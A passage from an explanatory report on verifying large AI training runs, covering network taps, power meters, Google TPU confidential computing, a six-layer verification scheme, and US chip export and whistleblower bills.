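If a set can be as large as a pod, the limit hardly affects even synchronous training. With sets of 256 chips, the limit would make synchronous steps at least three times as long. A developer could avoid most of that delay by treating each set as a learner and exchanging one fragment of the model at a time, as in Streaming DiLoCo.

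Ten pods would contain 360 such sets, far more learners than helped in the original DiLoCo tests, so small fixed sets could still make training less efficient. They could not reliably prevent it. Ansari found no quantitative study of a limit that would stop frontier training and still allow other large computing jobs.

### Monitors on cables and power lines

Using a separate monitor avoids having to trust the AI chip. Baker and colleagues propose placing such devices, called network taps, on the connections between chips or servers to record a random sample of the traffic. Sampling is necessary because an Ironwood host can send 50 gigabytes per second over the data-centre network, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 20 seconds.

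Connections between individual chips would reveal the most about a computation, but they are the hardest to tap because they carry terabytes per second and the manufacturers' designs are often secret. Taps between servers are easier to build but capture less information. The data-centre network is the right place to find out which pods share a run, though, because the pods exchange gradients over it.

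Encryption would hide the contents, but a tap could still record how much data left a pod, when, and where it went. Eight learners that regularly exchange data with one syncer would form a recognisable pattern. But copying checkpoints or training data between sites also produces heavy traffic, and a developer could disguise the pattern by sending data through other servers. According to Baker and colleagues, no one yet knows how to prove from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

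Power meters are simpler. They can show that chips were active, and an inspector can compare the active hours with the work that the developer declared. The formula is

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

For the ten-pod run, meters would show about 30 million active chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared 10^26 FLOP would take all of those hours. But if the developer had secretly reached 50%, the same chips could have performed another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, more than twice the EU's threshold. If an inspector assumed 50% to be safe, an honest developer who reached 40% would be unable to account for a fifth of its hours.

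More detailed power measurements could narrow the gap, because different computations have different patterns of power use. CSET's *AI Verification* describes monitors that measure the radiation a system gives off while it runs code, but says the method needs more research. Power patterns might also link pods that train in lockstep, but not learners that train asynchronously.

### Google's TPUs

Google already has much of the information that these devices would collect, because it long kept most TPUs in its own data centres. *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025) confirms that both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude train on TPUs.

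The optical switch settings show which cubes Google joined into a slice. Those switches work inside a pod, so their settings cannot show which slices in different pods belong to the same run. Google would need its records from the scheduler or the training software for that. An outsider would have to trust Google not to have changed any of these records.

| Record or device | What Google can learn | What an outside verifier would need |
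|---|---|---|
| Optical-switch settings | Which cubes formed a slice | A protected log of every change |
| Scheduler records | Which slices worked on one job | An independent check, such as traffic records |
| Signed statement from a TPU | Which software the chip ran | A design and signing key that outsiders have checked |
| Monitors on the data-centre network | Which pods exchanged data | Devices that both sides have inspected |
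| Power meters | When the chips were active | Sealed meters and regular inspections |

A protected log of the switch settings could be a useful first step, because it would show how Google divided its pods without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. The network monitors would be the most useful for a multi-pod run, since a verifier could use them without trusting the TPU.

Google announced the TPU 8tx in November 2026, and Google Cloud describes it as a system for "secure and confidential inference". Inference means running a trained model, so the 8tx might protect pods that generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Google has not announced the same feature for its training chip, the TPU 8t.

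Confidential computing also serves a different purpose from supervision. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google's version as a way to protect customers' data and verify its integrity. It could assure a laboratory that Google cannot read its model. A regulator could also use the signatures as evidence about a laboratory that rents TPUs, because the signatures come from another company's hardware. When Google trains Gemini, however, they would come from Google's own chips, so the evidence would not be independent of Google.

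Outsiders could reduce that problem by examining the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample, scanning it layer by layer and comparing it with the disclosed design. Google would have to reveal valuable details of its TPUs, and the examination would destroy the sampled chips.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would combine the technical devices with information from people. Their scheme is for international agreements on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It would have to establish that declared work took place as described, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. They propose six layers of evidence:

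- security features in the AI chips
- monitors on network connections
- power meters and other physical sensors, combined with replaying parts of the training
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

Each layer should be able to cover all four points. A layer is only as strong as its weakest point, because a violator will choose the easiest way round it. Suppose each layer has a 40% chance of catching a violation at that point. If the layers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

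1 − 0.6^6 ≈ 95%

If a small, loyal team defeats all three personnel layers at once, the three technical layers have only a 78% chance of succeeding. The layers are more useful when they fail for different reasons.

People may be the best source on a multi-pod run, because an engineer can know that two sites trained the same model even when their records do not match. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

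Under the proposed programme, relevant employees would regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Employees could use a computer that both sides supervise to compare the company's declarations with what they know about their own work. An employer could still involve only a few trusted people in a violation, and AI systems that take over engineering work would reduce the number of witnesses.

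Baker and colleagues expect that the personnel layers could start with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. That research would cover secure chip designs, network monitors, better tests for forged training records and more accurate estimates of utilisation. They recommend pilot projects, then attacks by skilled security testers, and only then large-scale production, but they don't say how many years the whole scheme would take.

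*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total.

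Research funding has been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 for devices such as guarantee processors, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

### American bills on chip location and whistleblowers

In the United States, lawmakers have approached these mechanisms mainly through export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed location checks for exported advanced chips. The think tank CNAS (2024) had suggested, as an incentive, exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

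The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would encourage people to report illegal exports. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill in April, and Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) shows no House vote after that.

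Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The bill would also protect their confidentiality and guard them against retaliation, Rocco writes in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The programme would cover violations of export controls, so it might help enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. An employee could report that two linked data centres were together supplying a Chinese company without a licence. The programme would not cover an American company that understated how much compute a domestic run used, unless the company had also broken an export rule.

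### Objections and replies

Many of these mechanisms require new chips, but data centres already contain millions of older ones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would avoid most of that expense because data centres could add them to existing machines. Putting one power meter on each rack of an Ironwood pod, rather than one on each chip, would reduce the number of meters from 9,216 to 144, though the measurements would be less precise.

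Critics also point out that a state can open and alter a chip in its possession. Ansari replies that doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive, and that inspectors may only need to detect tampering, not prevent it. This is a good answer to attacks on individual chips, but not to a flaw that a manufacturer secretly builds into all of them. Inspectors would also have to examine how the chips are designed and produced.

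Companies worry that monitors could expose their models, data and methods. A neutral facility like the one Shavit proposes would reduce this risk by reporting only whether a run passed. But if inspectors found something suspicious, they would probably need more details, any of which could reveal a trade secret.

Surveillance and political control are harder to deal with. A government could abuse its control of chip licences, as it could with any off switch. Baker and colleagues suggest a version in which the verifier sees every licence request but cannot refuse one, which removes the off switch. Others have proposed requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, but they might not agree in time.
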